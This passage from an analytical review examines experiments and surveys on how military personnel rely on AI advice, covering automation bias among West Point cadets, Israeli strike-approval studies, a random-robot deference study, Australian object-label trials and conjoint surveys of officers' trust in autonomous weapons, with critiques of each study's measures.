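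The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These rates are low partly because the totals include trials with correct advice, where this error was impossible. The researchers also fitted a model to only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for sex, age, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. The estimated error rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). If half the advice was wrong, the raw counts give similar rates of 7.8 per cent for cadets (20 of about 258 trials) and 18.0 per cent for civilians (143 of about 796).

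The real gap between cadets and civilians may be larger still, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets probably started with the right answer more often. If first answers were as accurate as during practice, cadets gave up a correct answer about 10 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about 35 per cent. These figures estimate w in the theory section, the chance that an operator follows a machine that is wrong. They are rough because participants had less time and worse pictures than during practice.

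Cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the message described extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. For the civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent, practically the same. (The levels are uncertain, because the study's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians. The difference between the groups appears in both sets.)

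The cadets adjusted their trust to what they were told about a system's testing, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of calibrated trust. That is the right response to an honest description, and armed forces want operators to ask how much testing a system has had. But in the experiment, advice from an adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right, so a misleading test report might raise cadets' trust as easily as an accurate one. To find out whether cadets can judge reliability for themselves, researchers would need to vary the adviser's actual accuracy and let cadets see the results.

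Cadets and civilians scored similarly on the overall trust scale (0.61 and 0.59), and these scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. The groups did differ on one item, which asked whether AI was on balance more accurate than humans. Civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7.

### What the aversion figure counts

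In the same easier trials, Kahn and colleagues also counted how often participants rejected correct advice, which they defined as algorithm aversion. They found 229 cases among the cadets (44.4 per cent) and 718 among the civilians (45.1 per cent). They concluded from these figures that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias had not made them less prone to algorithm aversion.

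A person can reject advice only after disagreeing with it. The researchers describe selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals of 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians look too large for that. They are close to the expected number of all easier trials with AI advice. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which should give about 524 trials for the 236 cadets and 1,560 for the 702 civilians. Because there were only two answers and the advice was right half the time, it would contradict the first answer in about half of these trials, however skilled the participants were. There should therefore be about 260 disagreements for the cadets and 780 for the civilians.

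The study's totals seem to include every easier trial with AI advice. If so, a cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the answer was counted as rejecting correct advice. The next table estimates how many real rejections there could have been, assuming first answers were as accurate as in practice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
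| Trials with correct advice (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Of those, trials in which the first answer was wrong | 59 | 382 |
| Trials counted as aversion | 229 | 718 |

The third row gives the maximum number of real rejections, which is far below the number in the fourth row. Time pressure probably made first answers worse than in practice, but that cannot explain the whole difference. Even if every cadet had guessed at random, only about 129 of the 258 first answers would have been wrong, so at least 100 of the 229 cases must be something other than a refusal to accept a correction.

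The measure also has a ceiling of about 50 per cent, because only half the advice was correct. Someone who identified every aircraft without the AI's help would reach that ceiling and appear as averse to the AI as possible. Both groups scored close to it, so they could have behaved quite differently despite their similar scores. Many cadets may have kept their answers because they were already right, while many civilians may have ignored a correction.

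Other researchers have dealt with this problem by leaving out agreements. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on themselves. They count only disagreements and calculate how often people adopt correct advice after a wrong first answer (r in the theory section) and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice (1 − w). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same rule, and *Knowing About Knowing* also limits its measure of appropriate reliance to disagreements.

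Some researchers include trials in which the person's first answer matches the advice, but they don't treat them as aversion. Raees and Papangelis describe an older scheme in which a person shows appropriate reliance by starting with the right answer, receiving correct advice and ending with the right answer. The same trial would therefore be a success under that scheme, excluded from Schemmer's and apparently a failure in the West Point count.

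The 44 to 45 per cent can safely be read as the share of the easier AI trials in which the advice was correct and the participant did not switch to it. It does not measure how often cadets refused a correction they needed, or whether civilians refused more often. Counting disagreements with right and wrong advice separately would answer both questions, and the researchers should be able to do this from their existing data.

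Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine. Comparing responses to AI and human advice is a better test of aversion to algorithms in particular. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds after AI advice and 6.1 per cent after human advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. For civilians the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither group seems to have particularly disliked algorithms in this task, but the cadets were less ready than the civilians to change their minds after advice from either source.

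### Why did the cadets make fewer mistakes?

The study cannot show that training caused the result, because the researchers did not train anyone or compare cadets before and after a course. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* nevertheless presents the result as an effect of training. Horowitz told Defense One that the result suggested training could be effective, but also that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

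The groups differed in more than military education. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians, and 59 per cent of the cadets had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36 per cent of the civilians. West Point selects its students, and the 236 cadets were volunteers, so they may have been more interested in AI than their classmates. The civilians came from all nine countries in the first survey, so some of the gap could be due to differences between Americans and people from other countries. The model adjusted for sex and for AI background, which included a science degree, but not for nationality.

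The surveys were also three years apart, and many people became familiar with chatbots in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person still knew little about AI in 2025. The first point is fair for the identification itself. The second fits badly with their own theory, which predicts that reliance changes most when people go from knowing nothing to knowing a little.

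If AI education explains the cadets' advantage, people with more AI background would probably have made fewer errors. In the model, background made no detectable difference, and neither did trust or practice scores. Only membership of the West Point group did, lowering the odds of following wrong advice by about 60 per cent. This leaves the cadets' advantage largely unexplained, but it does not refute the Dunning-Kruger account, because a straight-line model can miss a curved relationship.

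Many of the civilians may not have been trying very hard. During practice they had clear pictures, a guide, unlimited time and feedback, yet they were right only 52 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. Someone who clicked at random would start with the right answer half the time and then abandon it half the time, and so would appear to follow wrong advice in 25 per cent of the trials that contained it. A modest number of such people could account for a good part of the gap between 18 and 8 per cent. Raees and Papangelis raise the same worry about experiments with paid online participants. The researchers could check by counting how often people dropped an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, since random clickers would do this half the time and attentive people seldom would.

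The cadets' result still has some value. They made few errors in a task where bad advice could have misled them, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. But 20 mistakes by students at one academy are limited evidence. They are a better reason to run a proper trial of training, with similar personnel randomly assigned to different kinds of instruction, than to adopt any particular course.

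### How far the results apply to operators

In both experiments, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst using Maven usually sees the machine's answer first, as a box already drawn around a truck. Forming an independent view is harder with the answer on the screen, so the experiments may understate automation bias in that setting. Researchers need a first answer to tell whose judgment changed. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 asked for an answer first and only four showed the advice at the start, with some using both designs.

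The task also did not test for errors of omission. Participants saw one aircraft per round and were asked one question about it, so they could not overlook an aircraft that the machine had failed to flag. The cadets may be good at rejecting wrong labels but poor at searching for aircraft the machine has missed, which is a separate and more tedious task.

Ten rounds are too few to reproduce the complacency that Bainbridge described, which builds up as a machine keeps working acceptably. Real targeting software should be right much more than half the time, and an operator might see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one. The cadets' wariness could fade over that many rounds. If it lasted, it could become a handicap, because someone who seldom changes their mind will reject many useful corrections from a machine that is usually right when the two disagree. The experiment cannot show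 whether the cadets would become less wary by the right amount.

The study also treats every misidentification alike, although calling a friendly aircraft an enemy risks friendly fire, while calling an enemy aircraft friendly risks letting an attack through. Kahn and colleagues report how often participants followed wrong advice but not how often that advice was "enemy". Participants also didn't have to decide whether to fire, a decision that experiments with Israeli participants have examined.

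## Experiments on approving strikes

Several recent experiments go beyond identifying enemy aircraft and have participants decide, with a machine's advice, whether to attack. The results seem to conflict. Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from AI than when it came from human officers. Volunteers in an American study gave up correct judgements after a robot disagreed with them at random. Australian trainee officers made much the same decisions whether or not software labelled what they saw.

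### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. They ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged strike scenarios. Some participants received intelligence from the system and others from human intelligence officers, and the researchers varied the expected collateral damage. In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the University of Haifa's description of the project, the researchers had considered that personnel might either defer to AI because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because nobody can easily hold a machine to account.

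According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when human officers had supplied the intelligence, especially if collateral damage was high. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

The researchers call the pattern algorithmic aversion, by which they mean a preference for one source over another, not the rejection of advice that deserves to be followed. If participants approved 80 per cent of the officers' strikes and 70 per cent of the AI's (invented figures), they would count as averse. But if half the AI's targets were wrong, at least 20 of every 100 AI recommendations would still end in a wrongful strike. Whether a lower approval rate for AI is a mistake depends on which source is more accurate, which approval rates do not show. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that officers trust a machine more than a colleague, but weaker evidence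 that officers check the machine well enough.

The effect of collateral damage also has more than one possible explanation. People may distrust machines more when more lives are at risk. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, a civilian experiment that varied how serious a decision's consequences were, found algorithm aversion more often when the consequences were more serious. But the same pattern could appear even if trust did not change. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 90 per cent likely to be genuine if a colleague nominated it and 80 per cent likely if software did. If the expected civilian harm is small, the officer would approve the strike in either case. If the harm is so great that the officer wants to be 85 per cent sure, they would approve only the colleague's target. A constant difference in trust would then affect approvals mainly in the high-damage scenarios. Researchers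 could distinguish between the two explanations by asking participants how likely they thought each target was to be genuine.

Approval was also higher among people who felt vengeful towards the adversary, were male or held conservative political views. This list comes from a reader's comment on Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reproduces the study's abstract. The comment takes the traits from the paper's tables. People with more technological literacy were more certain of their decisions. As the comment describes them, vengefulness, sex and political views predict approval of strikes in general, which is different from trust in software. An officer who wants revenge may approve a target recommended by a machine without trusting the machine, and a course on the limits of AI would do little about that.

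### What showing the source data changed

The researchers also tested "explainable AI" features, which show users what a recommendation is based on. The reader's comment describes scenarios in the second experiment that came with three points of source data. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky goes slightly further, saying that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups.

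This result could be important for interface design, because it is easy to show three facts beside a recommendation. However, if only the second experiment included the source data, as the comment suggests, participants were not randomly assigned to see the data or not. Differences between the two samples could then account for some of the change.

A bigger difficulty is that closing the gap does not necessarily improve decisions. The table uses a hypothetical set of 100 AI recommendations, of which 80 are genuine targets. It compares the results for an officer who sees no source data with the results of two ways that seeing the data might raise approvals. As in the theory section, the penalty is 1 for a missed target and 20 for a wrongful strike.

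| | Strikes approved | Wrongful strikes | Missed targets | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source data | 52 | 4 | 32 | 112 |
| Data help the officer tell good targets from bad | 64 | 2 | 18 | 58 |
| Data make every recommendation more convincing | 64 | 8 | 24 | 184 |

The officer approves 64 strikes in both of the lower rows, so approvals alone would show the same reduction in aversion. But the explanation halves the number of wrongful strikes in one row and doubles it in the other. To find out which happens, researchers would need to include recommendations they know to be wrong, with source data in which a careful reader could find the error.

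Even accurate source data may mislead an operator if they are incomplete. For example, the operator might see three facts linking a man's phone to a fighter's, but not a fourth fact in the database, that the two men are cousins. Another commenter on Schneier's post asked how an analyst could judge whether the visible inputs were the only ones. An operator who can open the full file is in a better position than one who gets a selection, provided there is time to read it.

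### Giving way to a random robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a much more artificial task. Participants saw eight greyscale images of places for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One of the places then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and chose whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers reminded them that errors could mean the suffering and death of children.

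The robot agreed or disagreed at random. It told participants that it was fallible and that the final decision was theirs. They did not know its advice was random and never learned whether they had been right. In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8 per cent of the time. A second experiment, with 423 people online, produced a larger drop, from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. In both experiments, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in more than 60 per cent of disagreements.

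The published figures can be used to estimate how well people told good advice from bad, assuming their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree. On that assumption, when the robot disagreed, participants in the laboratory gave up a right answer about 53 per cent of the time (w in the theory section) and corrected a wrong one about 72 per cent of the time (r). They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not nearly well enough to make up for a robot that was usually wrong when it disagreed with them. The same calculation for the online experiment gives 70 per cent for right answers and 62 per cent for wrong ones. This conflicts with Holbrook and colleagues' report that online participants were less likely to abandon an answer when it was right, so the online estimates may be unreliable.

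These participants had reason to listen to the robot. Their average confidence in their first answer was only about 55 out of 100, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If that had been true, switching would have been sensible. The only clue that it was false was how often the robot disagreed. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should disagree with a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time in about four trials out of 12, if their errors are unrelated. The random robot disagreed in about six, a difference few people would notice.

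The robot's appearance had little effect. A life-sized robot in the room influenced people no more than the same robot on a screen. In the online experiment, people changed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box, compared with 67.9 per cent for a talking humanoid. This makes the result more relevant to targeting software, which rarely looks human.

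Participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified the target as civilian. This resembles the Israeli result and suggests they were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation. The robot still had a great deal of influence, both on decisions to attack and on decisions to spare people. Holbrook and colleagues state that the task does not model real military target identification.

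### Labels that made no detectable difference

In the Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked trainee officers to play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse, and clicked to shoot. In half of the scenarios the approaching person held a rifle or gun, and in the others a camera or phone. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels were in the style of commercial object-recognition software.

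In the first round, 54 participants saw clear video. They decided correctly in 78.6 per cent of clips with correct labels, 78.2 per cent without labels and 75.9 per cent with wrong labels. The researchers wondered whether the picture was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 new participants. Overall accuracy fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect.

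The second round had only about 108 decisions for each kind of label, so the margin of error on a comparison is roughly 12 percentage points, and a useful or dangerous effect could easily have gone undetected. The first round is more informative, with a margin of about 8 points. By the estimates above, participants in Holbrook's laboratory finished with the right answer about 91 per cent of the time after correct advice and 34 per cent after wrong advice. The labels clearly influenced the Australian gunners far less than that.

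In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an article on the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest several reasons. The briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong. People may also trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool. Many participants said that they stopped trusting the software after its first visible mistake, which would have come early because half the labels were wrong. Ignoring such software is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how the same people would treat software that was right nine times in ten.

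The gunners decided independently but were often wrong. The statistical model estimates that, in the clear clips with a wrong label, the chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when a person in military clothing carried a rifle and 32 per cent when the same person carried a camera. Holding fire was correct in the second case, so participants shot the person with the camera about two times in three. In the blurred clips they did so about four times in five. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues blame the camera's unusual shape. A good label ought to prevent such mistakes, but by the model's coefficients a correct one would have raised the chance of holding fire in the clear clips only from 32 to 35 per cent.

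The researchers nevertheless describe the participants as hesitant to fire. They report that people chose correctly 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. Those figures cannot be right if most people shot the person with the camera. The numbers fit the model much better if 96.1 per cent of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9 per cent of the decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots in the clear round hit someone who posed no threat, and the gunners were too quick to fire.

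Participants also stayed confident after wrong decisions, and were more confident in the blurred round than in the clear one. An operator like this is unlikely to be swayed by a label, whether it is right or wrong.

### Hard choices and the feeling of responsibility

Operators can get the facts wrong, as when a gunner mistakes a camera for a rifle, but sometimes the facts are clear and they must weigh an attack against the civilians it may kill. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and Caspar, 2024) introduced an experimental method for testing how autonomous systems affect such decisions and people's sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their effects.

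*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports an experiment of this type in which military cadets acted as drone operators. They decided whether to attack based on the number of enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. Each cadet completed one block of trials without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials.

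The cadets' sense of agency rose in the morally difficult trials on the implicit measure, which does not rely on asking people directly. But when asked, they said they felt less responsible while working with either AI. The lower responsibility is more worrying because it appeared with both the cautious and the aggressive system, so a designer could not remove it just by making the software reluctant to recommend attacks.

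How a weaker feeling of responsibility affects conduct is less clear. Dobos and colleagues describe moral buffering, in which a person who shares a decision with a machine feels less guilt if it goes wrong, and so takes less care. But responsibility could also explain why Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence. An officer who follows a colleague's advice can share the blame, whereas one who follows software may have to take it alone. Which effect occurs probably depends on how superiors in the unit assign blame. Refusing is safer for the officer if they punish following a bad recommendation but never rejecting a good one, and accepting is safer if they treat the system's approval as an excuse.

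Cadets may be as open to advice from people as from robots. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US cadets who worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from one in which all the soldiers, about 6 million, died and all the civilians were saved, to one in which about 4 million civilians died and all the soldiers were saved. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice.

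The results for robot and human advice were similar, but with groups this small the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points. There was also no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice simply because someone asked them again. Still, a written recommendation easily shifted choices about civilian lives, and the opposite recommendation easily shifted them back. A commander's stated priorities may be less settled than they seem when software always presents the same consideration first.

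### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. The table sets out the designs.

| Experiment | What participants had to go on | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence about a proposed strike | AI and human officers as the source | Fewer approvals for AI |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory of a brief image | Answers before and after a robot's advice | Frequent reversals |
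| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | A 20-second video | Correct, wrong and no labels | No detectable effect |
| *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* | Enemies present and civilian risk | Aggressive, conservative and no AI | AI influenced difficult decisions |
| Tossell and colleagues | A written dilemma | Choices before and after advice, from robot or human | About half changed, with either adviser |

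The first two rows of the table don't contradict each other, because one is about which source people prefer and the other is about how much they rely on a source they should ignore. Holbrook's participants had no human adviser. They might have given way to a person even more often than to the robot, and so shown the same preference as the Israelis while still relying far too much on the robot.

The evidence participants had probably explains most of the remaining difference. The Australians could watch a person and an object for 20 seconds. Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of a symbol, and those who resisted the robot were more confident at the start than those who gave way (about 66 against 49 in the laboratory). The Australians' own accounts also support this explanation. In the blurred round, fewer of them said that the labels had not affected them, although their decisions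 did not measurably change. An analyst who sees clear video may behave like the Australian gunners, while one who sees only a name and a score may behave more like Holbrook's volunteers.

Holbrook's and Tossell's participants all gave an answer before they received advice, and about half or more then changed it. Asking operators to record their own view first may therefore be less of a safeguard than it sounds. It does let a supervisor see when the machine's advice changed an operator's mind. The approval rates in the Israeli study cannot show this, because an officer who approved a strike might have done so whatever the source of the recommendation.

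The default action also matters. Participants in the Israeli experiments could decline to strike if they doubted the intelligence, so distrust of the AI and reluctance to kill both favored not striking. If the software advised against an attack, distrust would favor striking, but reluctance to kill would still favor holding back. The conservative AI in the cadets' drone task comes closer to this situation, because an operator who wanted to attack would have had to go against its advice.

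Differences in military expertise do not fully explain the results. Holbrook's participants were civilians, which may partly explain their deference, and the West Point cadets followed wrong advice much less often than civilians. But cadets also changed their choices in Tossell's experiment and in the drone task. Being a soldier may help someone recognise a rifle but not decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The cadets and the 81 Australian officers were also still in training. Of the Australians, four had combat experience and ten had operated a remote weapon.

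Time pressure explains less of these results than one might expect. Holbrook's participants saw each image very briefly but could then think for as long as they liked. They deferred to the AI because they lacked information, which more time would not have supplied. The Australians had more time than they needed, and some of them complained that the clips were too slow. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction* describes a drone task designed to test whether time pressure makes military participants rely more on AI in moral decisions, and notes that researchers have not explored the question enough. A deadline should matter most when checking is possible but slow, for example when an analyst would need another minute to open the original video.

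### From a calm task to a war

The participants in these experiments knew that their decisions would not kill anyone. Shereshevsky himself says that the Israeli result comes from a single study with clear limits. The result also seems at odds with reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved AI-nominated targets in as little as 20 seconds. A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The comparison with human officers partly addresses this problem, since people who want to look careful should be careful with both sources. But participants may also have known that trusting AI with a strike was controversial.

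Real combat differs from these experiments in ways that could make officers more or less willing to approve strikes. An officer may be more cautious when the deaths are real. But missing a target has worse consequences when comrades are in danger. Officers may also be angrier, and vengefulness was associated with higher approval in the Israeli experiments. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stressful situations make people more inclined to see human qualities in machines and to trust them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that real operations can last for hours, so fatigue could impair decisions, an effect that experiments with 20-second clips cannot measure.

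Familiarity could also weaken the aversion. The Israeli experiments tested how personnel responded to a replica in a set of scenarios, but an operator may use the real system every day for a year. Tossell's cadets had worked with their adviser for three months and showed no sign of preferring the human. This evidence is thin, but it fits the older finding that people check a machine less the longer it works acceptably.

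Operators on duty also have to follow orders, so their personal attitudes can affect their decisions less than in an experiment. If a headquarters expects its staff to approve 98 per cent of recommendations, operators who distrust AI can reject only 2 per cent without falling short. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how a change on the screen might shift the decisions of operators who are free to decide than to how many strikes a unit will approve.

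An exercise could test this more directly by adding recommendations known to be wrong to a normal day's workload. Organisers could attribute some of them to software and others to human analysts, then count how many the staff approve in the first hour and in the tenth. Staff would need to know that the exercise might contain false targets, but not which targets were false.

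## Surveys of what military personnel are willing to use

A targeting experiment usually tests one kind of machine, so it reveals little about which systems personnel would agree to use. Surveys can cover far more systems because respondents only have to read a description and give a rating, but the answers show only what respondents say they would be willing to use.

### How a conjoint survey works

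Suppose a researcher asks an officer to rate two systems. The first is fully autonomous, 99 per cent accurate and subject to international rules. The second shares control with a person, is 85 per cent accurate and is unregulated. If the officer prefers the first, the reason could be its accuracy, the rules or both, and the officer might have rated it even higher if it shared control with a person.

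A conjoint survey, a method common in market research, avoids this problem by choosing every feature of each description, or profile, at random. Across several hundred profiles, the autonomous systems are on average about as accurate and as well regulated as those with shared control. If the autonomous systems get lower ratings, autonomy is the likely cause.

Researchers usually report two numbers. The marginal mean is the average rating of all profiles that share a feature, such as full autonomy. The average marginal component effect is the average change in rating when one version of a feature replaces another, such as full autonomy replacing shared control. If the computer picks the features independently, this effect is roughly the difference between two marginal means.

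Both numbers are averages, so they can hide large differences. If full autonomy lowered trust by 0.18 in strike systems and did not change it in intelligence-gathering systems, and half the profiles were of each kind, the average drop would be 0.09, which is wrong for both.

The method also makes it harder for respondents to give the answer they think is expected. Almost any officer asked directly would say that civilian deaths matter, but when many features change at once, it is less obvious which one the researcher is interested in.

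### What senior US officers said they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint survey that Lushenko ran in October 2023 among officers studying at the US Army War College, where he teaches, and the Naval War College. The armed forces draw their future generals and admirals from these students, most of whom were between 36 and 55. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary, reports nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer rated nine profiles, which produced over 800 ratings.

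The officers read that US Army forces had adopted a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. Each profile then described the technology's platform, purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, contribution to the mission and regulation, as well as the civilian casualties, the soldiers saved, and another country that used it. Officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

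The table gives the average trust for the features with the clearest effects. Figures marked "about" combine a published average with a published effect.

| Feature | Less trusted version | More trusted version |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Highest toll: 0.47 | 0 to 2: about 0.78 |
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Control | Full autonomy: 0.59 | Shared: 0.68 |
| Regulation | None: about 0.58 | International: 0.67 |
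| Purpose | Strikes: about 0.61 | Intelligence collection: 0.68 |

Average trust fell below the midpoint only for the profiles with the highest civilian toll. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, or about 3.4 on the original five-point scale. Lushenko's 2024 summary describes the officers as questioning the merits of working with such machines, but the averages suggest mild trust that varied with the details of each profile.

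The officers seem to have answered with some care. Lushenko showed them one scenario twice, before and after the other nine, and their two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. But he describes the group as a convenience sample, so the averages may not hold for other American officers.

The size of each effect depends on how far apart the researcher set the alternatives, so the results do not show that the officers cared three times as much about civilian casualties as about precision. One respondent mentioned profiles with 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties, far more than 0 to 2. For precision, Lushenko followed an earlier survey of the American public, reported in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023), which used levels of 85, 90 and 99 per cent. A system that was right only half the time would probably have lost much more trust.

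The officers also saw in each profile how many civilians the technology had harmed and how many soldiers it had saved, which an operator never knows when deciding whether to use it. Trust, as Lee and See define it, concerns an uncertain outcome, whereas these officers were partly judging a known result. The survey is therefore good evidence that they would disapprove of a system after it had killed many civilians, but weaker evidence that they would refuse to switch it on beforehand.

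Some officers described a rule for weighing civilian casualties against US soldiers saved. One would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many soldiers. On average, though, trust depended more on civilian casualties than on soldiers saved, and it fell once civilian deaths exceeded about 20, however much the system contributed to the mission.

Lushenko emphasises international regulation, which raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. But trust was almost as high under US regulation (0.66, against 0.67 under international regulation), and the difference was not statistically significant. The officers wanted the technology regulated, but the results do not show that they cared who regulated it. The written comments give his emphasis more support, since one officer said international oversight was needed to ensure that the use of AI complied with international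 law.

### More wary of autonomy than the public

The officers trusted systems with shared control more than manually operated ones, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. Full autonomy troubled them most in systems meant to carry out strikes, a combination that lowered trust by 0.12. One officer wanted strike systems "without a human to hold accountable" to be more than 95 per cent accurate.

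Kreps and colleagues asked 1,008 American adults similar questions about AI in drones, cars, surgery, policing and social media. When the public's answers are converted to the officers' scale, moving from shared control to full autonomy lowered their trust by about 0.04, less than half the 0.09 drop among officers. Raising precision from the lowest to the highest level increased trust by similar amounts, 0.09 for the public and 0.11 for the officers. Some of the difference in how the two groups reacted to autonomy may come from the subject, since the officers were thinking about a war and most of the profiles shown to the public were not about war.

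*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) avoided that problem by asking Americans only about military systems. The level of autonomy had little effect on whether respondents thought a system was reliable. Respondents also blamed the military operator less for civilian deaths when the machine had more autonomy. Officers who cared mainly about escaping public blame might therefore favour autonomous systems. Officers' preference for shared control suggests another motive, perhaps a belief that people catch some of the machine's mistakes, although a court martial may not assign blame the way the public does.

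### A battlefield survey and a strategic conclusion

The survey described a battlefield technology that operated on the ground, in the air or in space, with possible uses including strikes and relaying communications. The 2026 paper nevertheless draws conclusions about AI in strategic decisions, such as how to respond when a crisis escalates. The 2024 summary describes the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield, which fits the survey's wording better.

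Lushenko argues that the results carry over because senior officers have to connect tactical operations to strategic aims, and so may judge AI by similar standards at every level. This is possible, but strategic advice is much harder to check than tactical advice. An analyst can look at a vehicle again to see whether it is a tank, but there is no comparable way to check whether a rival government is bluffing. An accuracy rate also means little for a crisis that has no close precedent.

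*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment at the same two colleges in the same month. Four groups of officers read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and a fifth group read a scenario that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. Compared with the fifth group, trust in AI used for strategic decisions was 18.8 per cent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower under human oversight. Lushenko concluded that officers' trust depends on both the level of decision and the type of oversight. If so, officers' ratings of a battlefield system are a poor guide to how they would rate a strategic adviser.

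The 2026 paper suggests that anyone who doubts the broader interpretation could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. This would be worthwhile because a false warning about a rival's intentions could cause far more harm than a misidentified truck.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

Kreps and colleagues use the term "trust paradox" for people's willingness to support or use AI that they do not trust. They asked respondents separately whether they supported each use of AI and whether they trusted it. Support was higher than trust for every kind of technology, by 0.054 on the 0 to 1 scale for armed drones and by 0.059 for police surveillance.

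These gaps are statistically significant but small. The gap for drones is what would result if about one in five respondents rated support one point higher than trust on the five-point scale and everyone else rated them equally. The survey shows that Americans support these technologies slightly more than they trust them. It doesn't show that Americans distrust them, since average trust was slightly above the midpoint.

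Among the officers, the gap between support and trust appeared mainly for tactical AI under machine oversight, in which the machine directs the people. Lushenko calls this "minotaur warfare". Officers supported it more than the other three kinds of AI and significantly more than they trusted it. He describes them as generally distrustful of all four, so "paradox" describes their views better than the public's.

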